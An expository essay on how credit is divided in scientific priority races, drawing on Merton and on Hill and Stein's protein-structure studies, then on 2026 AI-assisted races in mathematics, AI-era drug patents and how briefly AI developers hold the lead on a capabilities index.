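Anyone can use a published theorem or protein structure without paying, so the scientist who discovered it keeps only the credit. The sociologist Robert Merton made this argument in a 1957 paper on priority. Garfield, in *Ownership Rights in Science*, calls the paper a classic and credits it with showing that recognition by other scientists is central to both rewards and intellectual property in science. Merton attributed priority disputes to science's demand for originality, not to vanity. A scientist who came second has trouble proving originality, so even modest people fight for priority.

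In 1961 Merton examined "multiples", discoveries that several scientists make independently. He had collected 264 of them and concluded that multiples are the norm and that discoveries made by only one scientist are what need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes the strongest version of his claim, that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that appear to have had one discoverer. Merton thought that in many of these apparent exceptions, other scientists had been working on the same problem but stopped when they saw somebody else's paper.

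A list of multiple discoveries cannot show how common they are, because it leaves out discoveries made only once. It can also be hard to say whether two people found the same thing. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) relays a doubt about whether the famous simultaneous discovery of energy conservation was really one discovery.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared Merton's list with three other collections, including 1,434 cases that the psychologist Dean Simonton gathered over a decade. Discoveries with many finders would be very rare if finders arrived independently and at the same average rate for every discovery, but all four collections contain more of them than this would predict. Some problems may attract more researchers than others, or some finders may have learned from one another. In their own collection, Li and colleagues count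 papers as the same discovery if later papers cite each of them in place of the same earlier paper. They treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's work on DNA as independent of James Watson and Francis Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results.

### Does priority spread scientists across methods?

Dasgupta and David justified giving the first finder all the credit, even when a rival would soon have made the same discovery, on the grounds that nobody can verify that the runner-up worked independently. Strevens's 2003 paper, which set out the strict priority rule, defends it as a way of allocating scientists among competing lines of research. Society gains little from a second success, so giving no credit for one encourages scientists to try something their rivals are not already doing.

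Suppose two labs want to solve the same problem, and at most one of two methods can work. Method A solves it 50 percent of the time if one lab tries it and 60 percent if both do. Method B solves it 35 percent of the time if one lab tries it. If both labs use A, each has a 30 percent chance of coming first, so one of them does better by switching to B. The chance that somebody solves the problem then rises from 60 to 85 percent. If scientists gave full credit to every lab that had chosen the right method, both labs would stay with A because each would expect credit 60 percent of the time.

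The main objection is that priority still leaves too many scientists on the favourite method. In this example, the second lab adds only 10 percentage points to A's chance of success, so society gains from the lab switching to B whenever B's chance is above 10 percent, but the lab itself gains only above 30 percent. Hopenhayn and Squintani found the same distortion in the choice of problems. Priority therefore divides scientists between methods better than rewarding everyone who chose well, though not necessarily in the right numbers.

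### Finding the losers

To measure how scientists divide credit, researchers must find the losers of priority races, who often drop a project without publishing it. Hill and Stein found them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. Scientists work out most of these structures by growing crystals of a protein, passing X-rays through them, and building a model that fits the resulting pattern, and a project can take years.

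Journals require a team to deposit its structure in the archive before publication. The archive records the date but keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year. A team that loses the race and gives up after depositing its structure therefore still leaves a dated record.

Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if their proteins had at least half their sequence in common and the second team had deposited its structure before the archive released the first team's. The team with the earlier release won. Hill and Stein left out near-ties, in which the releases were less than two weeks apart. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of the 67,297 projects in the archive. Unlike Merton's list, these counts give a rate, but they cover only races in which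 both teams had nearly finished.

In one race, the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University both studied the structure of an enzyme bound to a partner protein. Leiden collected its X-ray data seven months before Irvine, but Irvine deposited its structure in an archive in March 2013, a week before Leiden. The archive released Irvine's structure in June and Leiden's in August. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a more specialised journal and received 39.

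Each losing team had finished its structure before it could see the winner's, so it would probably have come first if the winner had not existed. The order of finishing was not perfectly random, as teams from the top 50 universities made up 28 percent of winners and 22 percent of losers. But when Hill and Stein used the teams' records to predict their citations, the predictions were only about 6 percent higher for winners. Adjusting for such differences lowered the estimated citation loss from about 24 to 21 percent.

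### What second place costs

The table gives the results for projects. The losers' figures are the winners' averages minus the estimated effect of losing, and the last column gives the winner's share of each outcome, calculated with the formula.

| Outcome | Winners | Losers | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 87.9% | 85.3% | 51% |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32.0% | 25.8% | 55% |
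| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 22.8 | 56% |
| Among the most-cited tenth of papers | 14.9% | 11.3% | 57% |

The split is close to even on every measure, so these races were a long way from winner-take-all.

Decisions by journal editors and reviewers account for most of the difference in citations. When both papers reached a ranked journal, the loser received 16 percent fewer citations than the winner, but only 4 percent fewer after Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal each appeared in. Leading journals seldom accept a paper once they know that somebody else was first. Among the losing papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, 90 percent were already under review when the winner's structure was released.

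The size of the loss also depends on the gap between the two releases. Papers released within a month of each other received equal citations. At a gap of eight months, the loser received about half as many as the winner, which gives the winner about 67 percent of the pair's total. Some of this difference may arise because weaker teams take longer to publish. If the delay itself is responsible, faster research tools would make scientific credit more even by shortening the gap between rivals' releases. They would not do the same for patents under a first-to-file rule.

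Hill and Stein found 1,778 projects in which a rival's structure came out after a team had collected its X-ray data but before it had deposited its own structure, and the team continued anyway. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that had already deposited. They more often added further structures to their papers, wrote about what the protein does as well as its shape, and used a known structure as a template for their own. They received 28 percent fewer citations than the winners. Their use of known structures as templates suggests that losers can benefit from spillovers. Thompson and Kuhn found a similar difference in direction in patent races, where the winners' later work was more closely related to the original patent than the losers' was. Hill and Stein's data omit teams that dropped their projects before depositing anything, so losing early may hurt teams more than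 these results show.

### What scientists expect

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, asking them to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project. The biologists thought there was a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first. If that happened, they expected to receive 41 citations for every 100 that the winner received, which would give the winner 71 percent of the combined citations (100/141).

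In the archive's records of the real races most like this scenario, scientists had an 8 percent chance of losing, and losers received about 14 percent fewer citations. Multiplying these figures gives an expected loss of about 1 percent of citations from a possible rival. The biologists believed this loss was about 16 percent.

A team must decide whether to hurry before it knows if it has a rival, let alone what it would lose by coming second. Its behaviour therefore depends on what it believes about the race, even if those beliefs are wrong. Teams in a field that divides credit almost evenly can race as hard as teams in a field where the winner takes most of it, if they believe that coming second would leave them with little.

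These figures may somewhat overstate the gap. Only 9 percent of the biologists contacted took part, and those who worry about rivals may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of competing papers that overlap with theirs in ways the archive's measure of similarity misses.

### Whether one win helps the next

Losing a race can affect a scientist's later career, especially if the loss comes early in it. The next table compares losers with winners in the five years after the race, leaving out the race papers themselves. Novices are scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less.

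| Effect of losing | Novices | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing at all in medicine or the life sciences | 12% lower | Less than 1% lower |
| Chance of publishing another structure | 11% lower | 5% lower |
| Citations to later papers | 34% fewer | 16% fewer |

Losing did not significantly change how many papers scientists published, so the main effect on those who stayed was that their later work attracted less attention. That could put them at a disadvantage in the next race, because reputation affects how credit is divided. Hill and Stein classed each lab as well known or little known based on the number of citations predicted from its record.

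| Winner | Loser | Winner's share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| Well known | Little known | 65% |
| Equal reputation | Equal reputation | 55% |
| Little known | Well known | 46% |

When a well-known lab lost a race to a little-known one, it still received 54 percent of the citations. In races between such labs, coming first raised either lab's share by 11 percentage points, while a well-known winner's share was 19 points higher than a little-known winner's. The two labs' structures were about equally accurate, so better data probably do not explain the difference. Merton described this pattern in 1968 and named it the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel about giving more to those who already have.

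These findings suggest that a lead can grow, because a win brings citations, and citations build a reputation that attracts more credit for the next discovery. But Hill and Stein did not test whether winners went on to win more races, and the effects on careers were smaller and less certain after ten years. The evidence that a win brings more attention to a scientist's later work is stronger than the evidence that it helps the scientist make the next discovery.

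### Rushing the most important work

Charles Darwin complained that attaching the first describer's name to a species rewarded hasty and careless work. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested a general form of this complaint. In their model, a scientist can improve a project by working on it longer, but a rival may publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists rush those projects the most.

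Hill and Stein measured each structure's promise by predicting its citations from what scientists knew beforehand, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The archive also provides objective measures of how well a team did its work, regardless of the protein's importance. These include how much detail the X-ray data contain and how well the proposed model fits them.

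Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6 percent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, measured from when the X-ray data were collected, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Their papers also had about one more author each. Scientists crowd towards promising problems, as the objection to the priority rule predicts, but we cannot tell from these figures whether too many of them do so.

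Promising proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the difference in quality by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore used a comparison group, the structural genomics consortia, which are publicly funded groups that aim to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. Since they care less about priority, they should have less reason to rush.

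The consortia spent slightly longer on promising structures than on less promising ones, while other teams spent less time on them. Hill and Stein subtracted the consortia's pattern from the other teams' and estimated that competition shortened work on promising structures by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. This assumes that promising proteins are harder by the same amount for both groups. The effect on quality could be larger, because the consortia may also feel some pressure to be first. The time estimate is less reliable, because the archive does not record how long teams spent growing crystals.

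A survey experiment by Hill and Stein provides more direct evidence. They randomly assigned 309 structural biologists to imagine either that they almost certainly had a rival or that they almost certainly did not. Those who imagined a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks and were 5 to 10 percent less inclined to repeat the main experiment or run additional ones. These are stated intentions, but because participants were randomly assigned, the difficulty of the project cannot explain the difference.

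Lower quality can make a structure less useful. One published guideline for designing drugs from protein structures sets minimum standards for detail and fit. About 35 percent of the structures from outside the consortia did not meet the standard for detail, and 45 percent did not meet the standard for fit. Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the quality lost to competition, but the first improved version appeared after an average of 3.1 years.

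Improving a structure usually means growing new crystals and starting again. Assuming a cost of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The upper figures count every repeated structure, whether or not it was better than the original, and scientists may repeat a structure for reasons unrelated to racing. The lower figures count only repeats that improved on the original in full, but some of those might also have happened without a race. The estimates also leave out the benefit of having the first version sooner, so they do not show that racing was harmful on balance.

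Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, others would usually leave that team to finish the structure. Hill and Stein point out that this ended the race at a sensible point. Having several teams try to grow crystals helps because success is uncertain, but a second team adds little to building the model, which depends more on time and care. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

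### How far one field speaks for others

The evidence on rushing covers more fields than the figure for the winner's share. Hill and Stein put their hypothetical questions to researchers in nine other fields, from ecology to optics, and received 8,237 replies in all. In every field, researchers who imagined a likely rival planned to finish sooner, and in nearly every field they planned fewer checks. Structural biologists stood out in how strongly they expected important projects to attract rivals. That makes sense in a field with a clear list of unsolved proteins. The rush towards important problems may be weaker where scientists disagree about which problems matter.

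Nobody has measured the winner's share as cleanly outside structural biology, and it could be higher or lower in other fields. A protein has one structure, so a second paper on it adds less than a second paper on the minimum wage, which can use other data and methods. That would make the winner's share higher in structural biology than in economics. But a second experiment helps confirm the first, so the runner-up in structural biology may get more credit than a mathematician who is second to prove a theorem.

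The archive may also make the split more even, because a runner-up can use its deposit date to prove that it finished before the winner's structure became public and therefore worked independently. If editors and readers take that date into account, runners-up in fields without such a record probably receive less than 44 percent of the credit.

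## What AI has done to races for discoveries

Computers can now do most of the work in mathematics, unlike in structural biology. AI models search for a proof, and a proof checker such as Lean then checks every step. AI has therefore changed races fastest in mathematics and theoretical computer science, where the records of several 2026 races give exact dates.

### A million-dollar problem in 88 hours

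The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For decades, nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowing up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Under the official problem statement, a proof of blowup counts even if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The simpler Euler equations describe fluids without friction.

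On August 15, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force, according to Live Science. They used AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that they had a Lean-checked proof by August 22 and planned to spend more time making it readable.

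OpenAI entered the race late. According to its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour on September 1 that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, so they set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 AI agents worked together for about 50 hours and produced a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved its agents to Navier–Stokes, and on September 5, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of blowup with a smooth force. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

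After hearing that word of their progress had reached OpenAI, Buckmaster and Alpöge published just before midnight on September 7. OpenAI announced its results 12 hours later. It conceded priority for the forced Euler result, claimed the Navier–Stokes result for itself and said it would not claim the prize money.

The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI's work was independent. Buckmaster had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and he pointed out that almost nobody else was trying to use a smooth force. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models, but thought this unlikely. According to a stronger statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system.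 Outsiders cannot check either account, because only OpenAI knows what went into the model.

Much of the credit has gone to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who did not finish first in either race. Both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by the pair, who had already produced blowups with a rougher force. In Quanta Magazine, Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

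Scientific American noted that some mathematicians might call the outside force a loophole. On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao described the proof that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster and Alpöge had settled the version that many experts cared about 73 days after a rival team became the first to satisfy the prize rules.

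The case also runs against the theory of pre-emption, in which a visible lead makes a follower quit. A rumour of a lead made OpenAI enter. It could cover in days ground that had taken its rivals months, so their head start was worth little. The rumour also suggested that current AI models could solve such problems, which is a useful spillover even for someone who never sees the work. (The rumour was wrong, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved Navier–Stokes.)

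Competition also made the first papers worse. Buckmaster apologised for publishing early and described one of the three papers as "AI slop". Hill and Stein found that competition also lowers the quality of the protein structures that researchers produce. In this case the proof was checked in Lean, so rushing made it harder to understand but not incorrect.

### A hypothesis refuted twice

The second race ended nearly in a tie. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis, which held that every method of solving 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double the minimum time. Computer scientists used the hypothesis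 to argue that many other problems are hard too.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, with a version checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own within about a day. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input, and describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent.

OpenAI published first, but Anthropic may have discovered the algorithm first, since its model had it ten days before OpenAI's announcement. That earlier date could have decided the case under the old American patent rule, but it would not matter under a first-to-file rule or the strict priority rule in science.

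The one-day gap is weak evidence of how close in time the two discoveries were. A company with a finished result has a strong reason to publish as soon as a rival does, so two announcements can come a day apart even if one company made the discovery weeks earlier. AI companies have no public archive like the one for protein structures, so outsiders must rely on the dates the companies give.

People then improved on the machines' work. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reported on October 28 that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs, and it recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. An even simpler proof, described in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026), followed a month later. These later proofs built on a public result, so they show how quickly spillovers can occur once a company publishes.

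The race was only for credit, because the algorithm has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best theoretical bound tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

### Close finishes, few finishers

| Discovery | First to announce | Next to announce | Gap | Credit |
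|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler blowup | Buckmaster and Alpöge, with a force, September 7 | OpenAI, without a force, September 8 | 12 hours | OpenAI concedes the forced version |
| Navier–Stokes blowup | OpenAI, with a force, September 8 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, without a force, November 20 | 73 days | OpenAI claims the forced version; Buckmaster questions how it got there |
| Exponential time hypothesis | OpenAI, October 26 | Anthropic, October 27 | About a day | OpenAI published first; Anthropic says it worked independently |

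These cases may show that AI has cut the time between independent discoveries of the same result to days, so being first matters less than it did. They may instead show that a few companies with unreleased models now win most of the important races and everyone else can no longer compete.

The best support for the second reading is OpenAI's release of October 6. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in a single night. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fully solved 63 percent of the problems and special cases of another 27 percent. By then it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. It published its prompts for only ten.

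The companies draw freely on public research. *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Methods therefore spread from universities to companies more easily than they spread back, although the finished proofs are public.

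Researchers outside AI companies can be at a disadvantage simply because they have older models. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes a problem that a theorem he proved in 2016 left open. He tried GPT-5.5 on it and made little progress. A month later, OpenAI had a proof that continued from where his earlier paper ended.

Access to AI models seems to matter more than money. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the average cost of a result in the October release at $100 to $1,000, which many university departments could afford. Some famous problems need enormous computing power, but others need only a good enough model. Anthropic's model used 14 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model writes, to find its 3-SAT algorithm, while OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes, more than 9,000 times as many.

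Outsiders still compete in these races. Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro, a model that OpenAI sells to the public, to solve one of the 100 problems on the mathematician Ben Green's list. The website Left to Solve lists 57,410 open problems and lets anyone send an AI agent to try one, using a proof checker to determine which solutions count. OpenAI's system solved only 372 of about 4,000 problems the company gave it, leaving more than 90 percent of them for others.

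The lead also changes hands among the companies. OpenAI's October release included a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Alpöge proved the full hypothesis with internal Claude models on November 20, 45 days after OpenAI's partial result.

Both readings fit the evidence if they describe different groups of competitors. The few with the best models finish close together, while the others are at least one model release behind. This matches the earlier calculation, in which races were close when competitors had equal tools and had a favourite when they did not.

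Neither reading establishes that the winner takes all the credit, and nobody has measured the winner's share in these races. In structural biology, papers released within a month of each other received equal citations. If mathematicians assigned credit the same way, OpenAI and Anthropic would get almost equal credit for refuting the exponential time hypothesis. But a second proof of a theorem may add less than a second experiment does, and the public may remember only the first announcement.

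In a race for a record, the winner gets the whole title but may soon lose it. An elliptic curve is a kind of equation, and its rank measures how rich its supply of rational solutions is. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006 raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine. The previous step, from 28 to 29, had taken 18 years. The next three steps took about four months, so each new record stood only briefly.

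### How much faster discovery has become

In August 2026, AI's effect on races for discoveries still depended heavily on the field. In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for changes of pace in public records of discoveries. Reported security flaws had risen sharply. In the software library OpenSSL, for instance, they rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had sped up somewhat, while seven measures of progress in algorithms showed no clear change.

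The figure for one of the seven measures, the matrix-multiplication exponent, was out of date within two months. The exponent describes how the work of multiplying two large grids of numbers grows with their size. Cunningham and Rush noted that six improvements since 2010 had lowered it by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large.

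Mathematics had clearly accelerated by December. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as solved in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no more than four were solved in any year.

More discoveries do not always bring proportionally more value. Cunningham and Rush found that the number of security flaws attackers used grew much more slowly than the number reported. In June 2026, Brand found in *Where is the acceleration of science?* that researchers were posting more papers, but that a typical paper did not contain more theorems, figures or tables.

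A faster pace also uses up the best-known problems. Tao (2026) compares good open problems to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent endless questions, such as the value of a remote digit of pi, but few of them teach mathematicians anything. If the leading companies solve the good problems first, a university that gets the same AI model six months later will find fewer left. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, competing researchers likewise use up the most rewarding questions too early.

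Some of AI's early wins came where few people were racing. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had made little progress on it because they believed it was true. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* also quotes Thomas Bloom as saying that people still played a vital part in digesting and improving the proof.

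### Paying for understanding

Universities and conferences have begun to change what they reward. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, adopted experimental rules for 2027, which its programme committee set out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each must include a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI. The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two editions.

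Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change in hiring. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and would test more carefully whether the candidate understands them. The test could be a blackboard talk without slides.

Both changes make it less valuable to produce many small results quickly, but they do not remove the incentive to be first with a big one. A candidate who can submit only three works may care even more about winning the race for each of them. Fortnow also worries that departments might reward skilful prompting and access to expensive models. Testing candidates' understanding helps with the prompting problem, but a candidate with a better model can still have more impressive theorems to explain.

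Hexagon, the site where Anthropic posted its 3-SAT paper, labels each paper with how it was produced. Anthropic's paper is labelled as mostly written by AI and partly understood by people. Such labels could help readers divide credit if authors fill them in honestly. Fortnow expects people to word their disclosures carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once jobs depend on them.

These rules don't bind AI companies, which don't need tenured posts. The rules may still preserve a reward for people who come second but explain a discovery well, as O'Donnell did with 3-SAT. That would fit Vale and Hyman's view that reputation in science comes partly from what happens after the first disclosure.

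### Drugs still have to pass trials

Much of the race to develop a drug comes after the compound is found, because no program can check a drug in hours. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, an experimental treatment for scarred lungs, and announced in February 2021 that it had chosen the compound after less than 18 months of work. The company says the first patient in its Phase 3 trial, usually the last large test before approval, received a dose on September 9, 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

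On that schedule, choosing the drug would account for about a year and a half out of ten or eleven. Even if AI had made the choice instantly, the whole process would have been only about 14 percent shorter. Two companies with the same AI might choose their compounds a week apart, but which one reached the market first would depend on recruiting patients, getting clear results and satisfying regulators. Praluent, for example, got a month ahead of Repatha through a fast-review voucher, which did not depend on who found a molecule first.

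AI is making the early stage of drug development more crowded. OpenAI announced on November 24, 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, which usually requires specialised biology models. About 11 percent of the designs bound to their targets, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. Binding is only a first step towards a medicine, but if many companies can reach it cheaply, more of them will have candidates to test.

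Established firms may have an advantage in choosing among those candidates. Studies cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) found that AI helps most with drugs of medium novelty and in companies with enough expertise to filter out false leads. The same paper cites evidence that AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, led scientists to do more basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown. So a research tool can also make neglected problems easier to study and reduce some of the crowding around popular ones.

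The race to build AI tools for discovery has been quick, and coming second has still been worthwhile. On May 8, 2024, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, but they did not release its code at first. Chai Discovery, a start-up, released a comparable model called Chai-1 on September 9. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code on November 11, for non-commercial use. Within a week, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, which anybody could use commercially. The leader's advantage lasted between four and six months, partly because rivals could read the published method and train on the public Protein Data Bank.

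### Who can patent what an AI invents

A drug company can race for a patent long before its trials finish, but American law requires a human inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court refused to let Stephen Thaler name his AI system as an inventor. The US patent office's guidance of November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. A person who uses AI can patent an invention if they conceived it, meaning they formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention in their own mind.

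This rule changes the prize for the most automated research. Suppose a company asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein, and the AI designs one that no person had thought of. If nobody at the company conceived the molecule, nobody can validly patent it. The company may prefer to keep it secret, or have its chemists modify it enough to count as inventors. If the company publishes the molecule instead, rivals cannot patent it either, because it is no longer new.

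The rule also gives companies that want patents a reason to stress the human contribution to a discovery, while AI companies like to stress the model's. Anthropic's note that its model found the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input makes the model look impressive, but the same statement in a drug patent application could get the claim rejected. A patent examiner who sees only the application will find it hard to check how much people contributed.

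A quicker discovery can reduce the value of a drug patent, even when the invention qualifies for one. A patent lasts 20 years, so a company that files at the start of nine years of testing has about 11 years left to sell the drug under patent. American law can restore up to five years lost to testing and regulatory review.

### Data, displacement and distant ideas

The economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern anticipated some of this in a 2018 paper, before AI could prove theorems. They described AI as a general-purpose method of invention. According to a summary by Bazzichi and colleagues, they argued that firms would have an incentive to race for control of critical datasets and of algorithms for particular uses. A company with exclusive data could then win one discovery after another in the same field.

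The cases support this argument only in part. The data behind AlphaFold 3 were largely public, and rivals caught up within months. In mathematics, the papers used to train models are also mostly public, but outsiders lack the latest model. Private data should matter more in drug research, where companies keep the results of many failed experiments. Customers' work with a company's tools is another private source of data, as the quarrel over Buckmaster's prompts suggests. Even if OpenAI gained nothing from that work, a mathematician who suspects otherwise may stop using a rival's model or publish sooner than planned.

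Bazzichi and colleagues ask whether AI leads firms to attempt bolder inventions. In their model, a firm invents by combining two existing ideas and chooses how far apart those ideas are. Distant combinations succeed less often but earn more when they do. The winner has a monopoly until the next invention displaces it. AI can do a given share of the research tasks, and it raises the chance of success most for distant combinations.

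But AI helps rivals as well, so each winner's monopoly ends sooner. Suppose a product earns 10 a year, the discount rate is 5 percent and a rival replaces the product after ten years on average. The product is then worth 10/(0.05 + 0.1), or about 67. If the average falls to two years, it is worth 10/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 18. Each winner still takes the whole market, but the prize is worth almost three-quarters less.

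Under certain conditions, the first effect is stronger when AI does few of the tasks, and the second is stronger when it does many. Companies therefore become bolder at first, then shift to small, safe improvements as automation increases. Knowledge may still grow faster because the small improvements come more often. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that if each invention adds less than a certain amount to knowledge, society would gain if companies pursued bigger advances than they choose to.

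The claim that AI makes distant ideas easier to combine fits mathematics better than the claim that fear of a short monopoly makes researchers timid. Sauer's technique, for example, appeared in solutions to two problems that he thought could not have been further apart. But a better product cannot displace a proved theorem, so that fear should not deter mathematicians. The risk of a short monopoly is more relevant to rank records, which now last weeks instead of years, and to products such as drugs, where trials slow down the next rival as well as the first.

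According to Bazzichi and colleagues, Hao and others studied papers published from 1980 to 2025 and found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6 percent. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference does not measure how much AI raises a given person's output. The narrowing is small, but it suggests that researchers with similar tools may crowd onto similar problems, which would produce more races and more duplicated work.

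## How long AI developers' leads last and how much AI speeds their research

To measure a lead, researchers need a scale that covers models from different companies and years. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines results from dozens of tests into a single score, so it can rank models that were given different tests. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

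In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. At that pace, a one-point gain takes just under four weeks.

### How often first place changes hands

The table lists models that led the index between December 2024 and March 2026. Each time lead is the time until another developer released a model that scored at least as high, calculated from Epoch AI's published scores and release dates.

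| Leading model | Released | Score | First match by another developer | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 31, 2025 | 144.6 | o3 (OpenAI) | 2 weeks |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 16, 2025 | 147.3 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 12 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 7, 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 15 weeks |
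| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 11, 2025 | 154.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 5, 2026 | 155.9 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 19, 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 weeks |

None of these leads lasted four months, and half lasted about three weeks or less. First place passed between OpenAI and Google at least six times in just over eleven months. This looks like leapfrogging within a small group of companies.

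Leads were probably longer in 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March of that year, and Anthropic had passed it by June 2024 at the latest, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher, so OpenAI's lead could have lasted up to fifteen months. Leads have shortened since then partly because developers release models more often. OpenAI alone released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between November 2025 and April 2026, and each release was a chance to retake first place.

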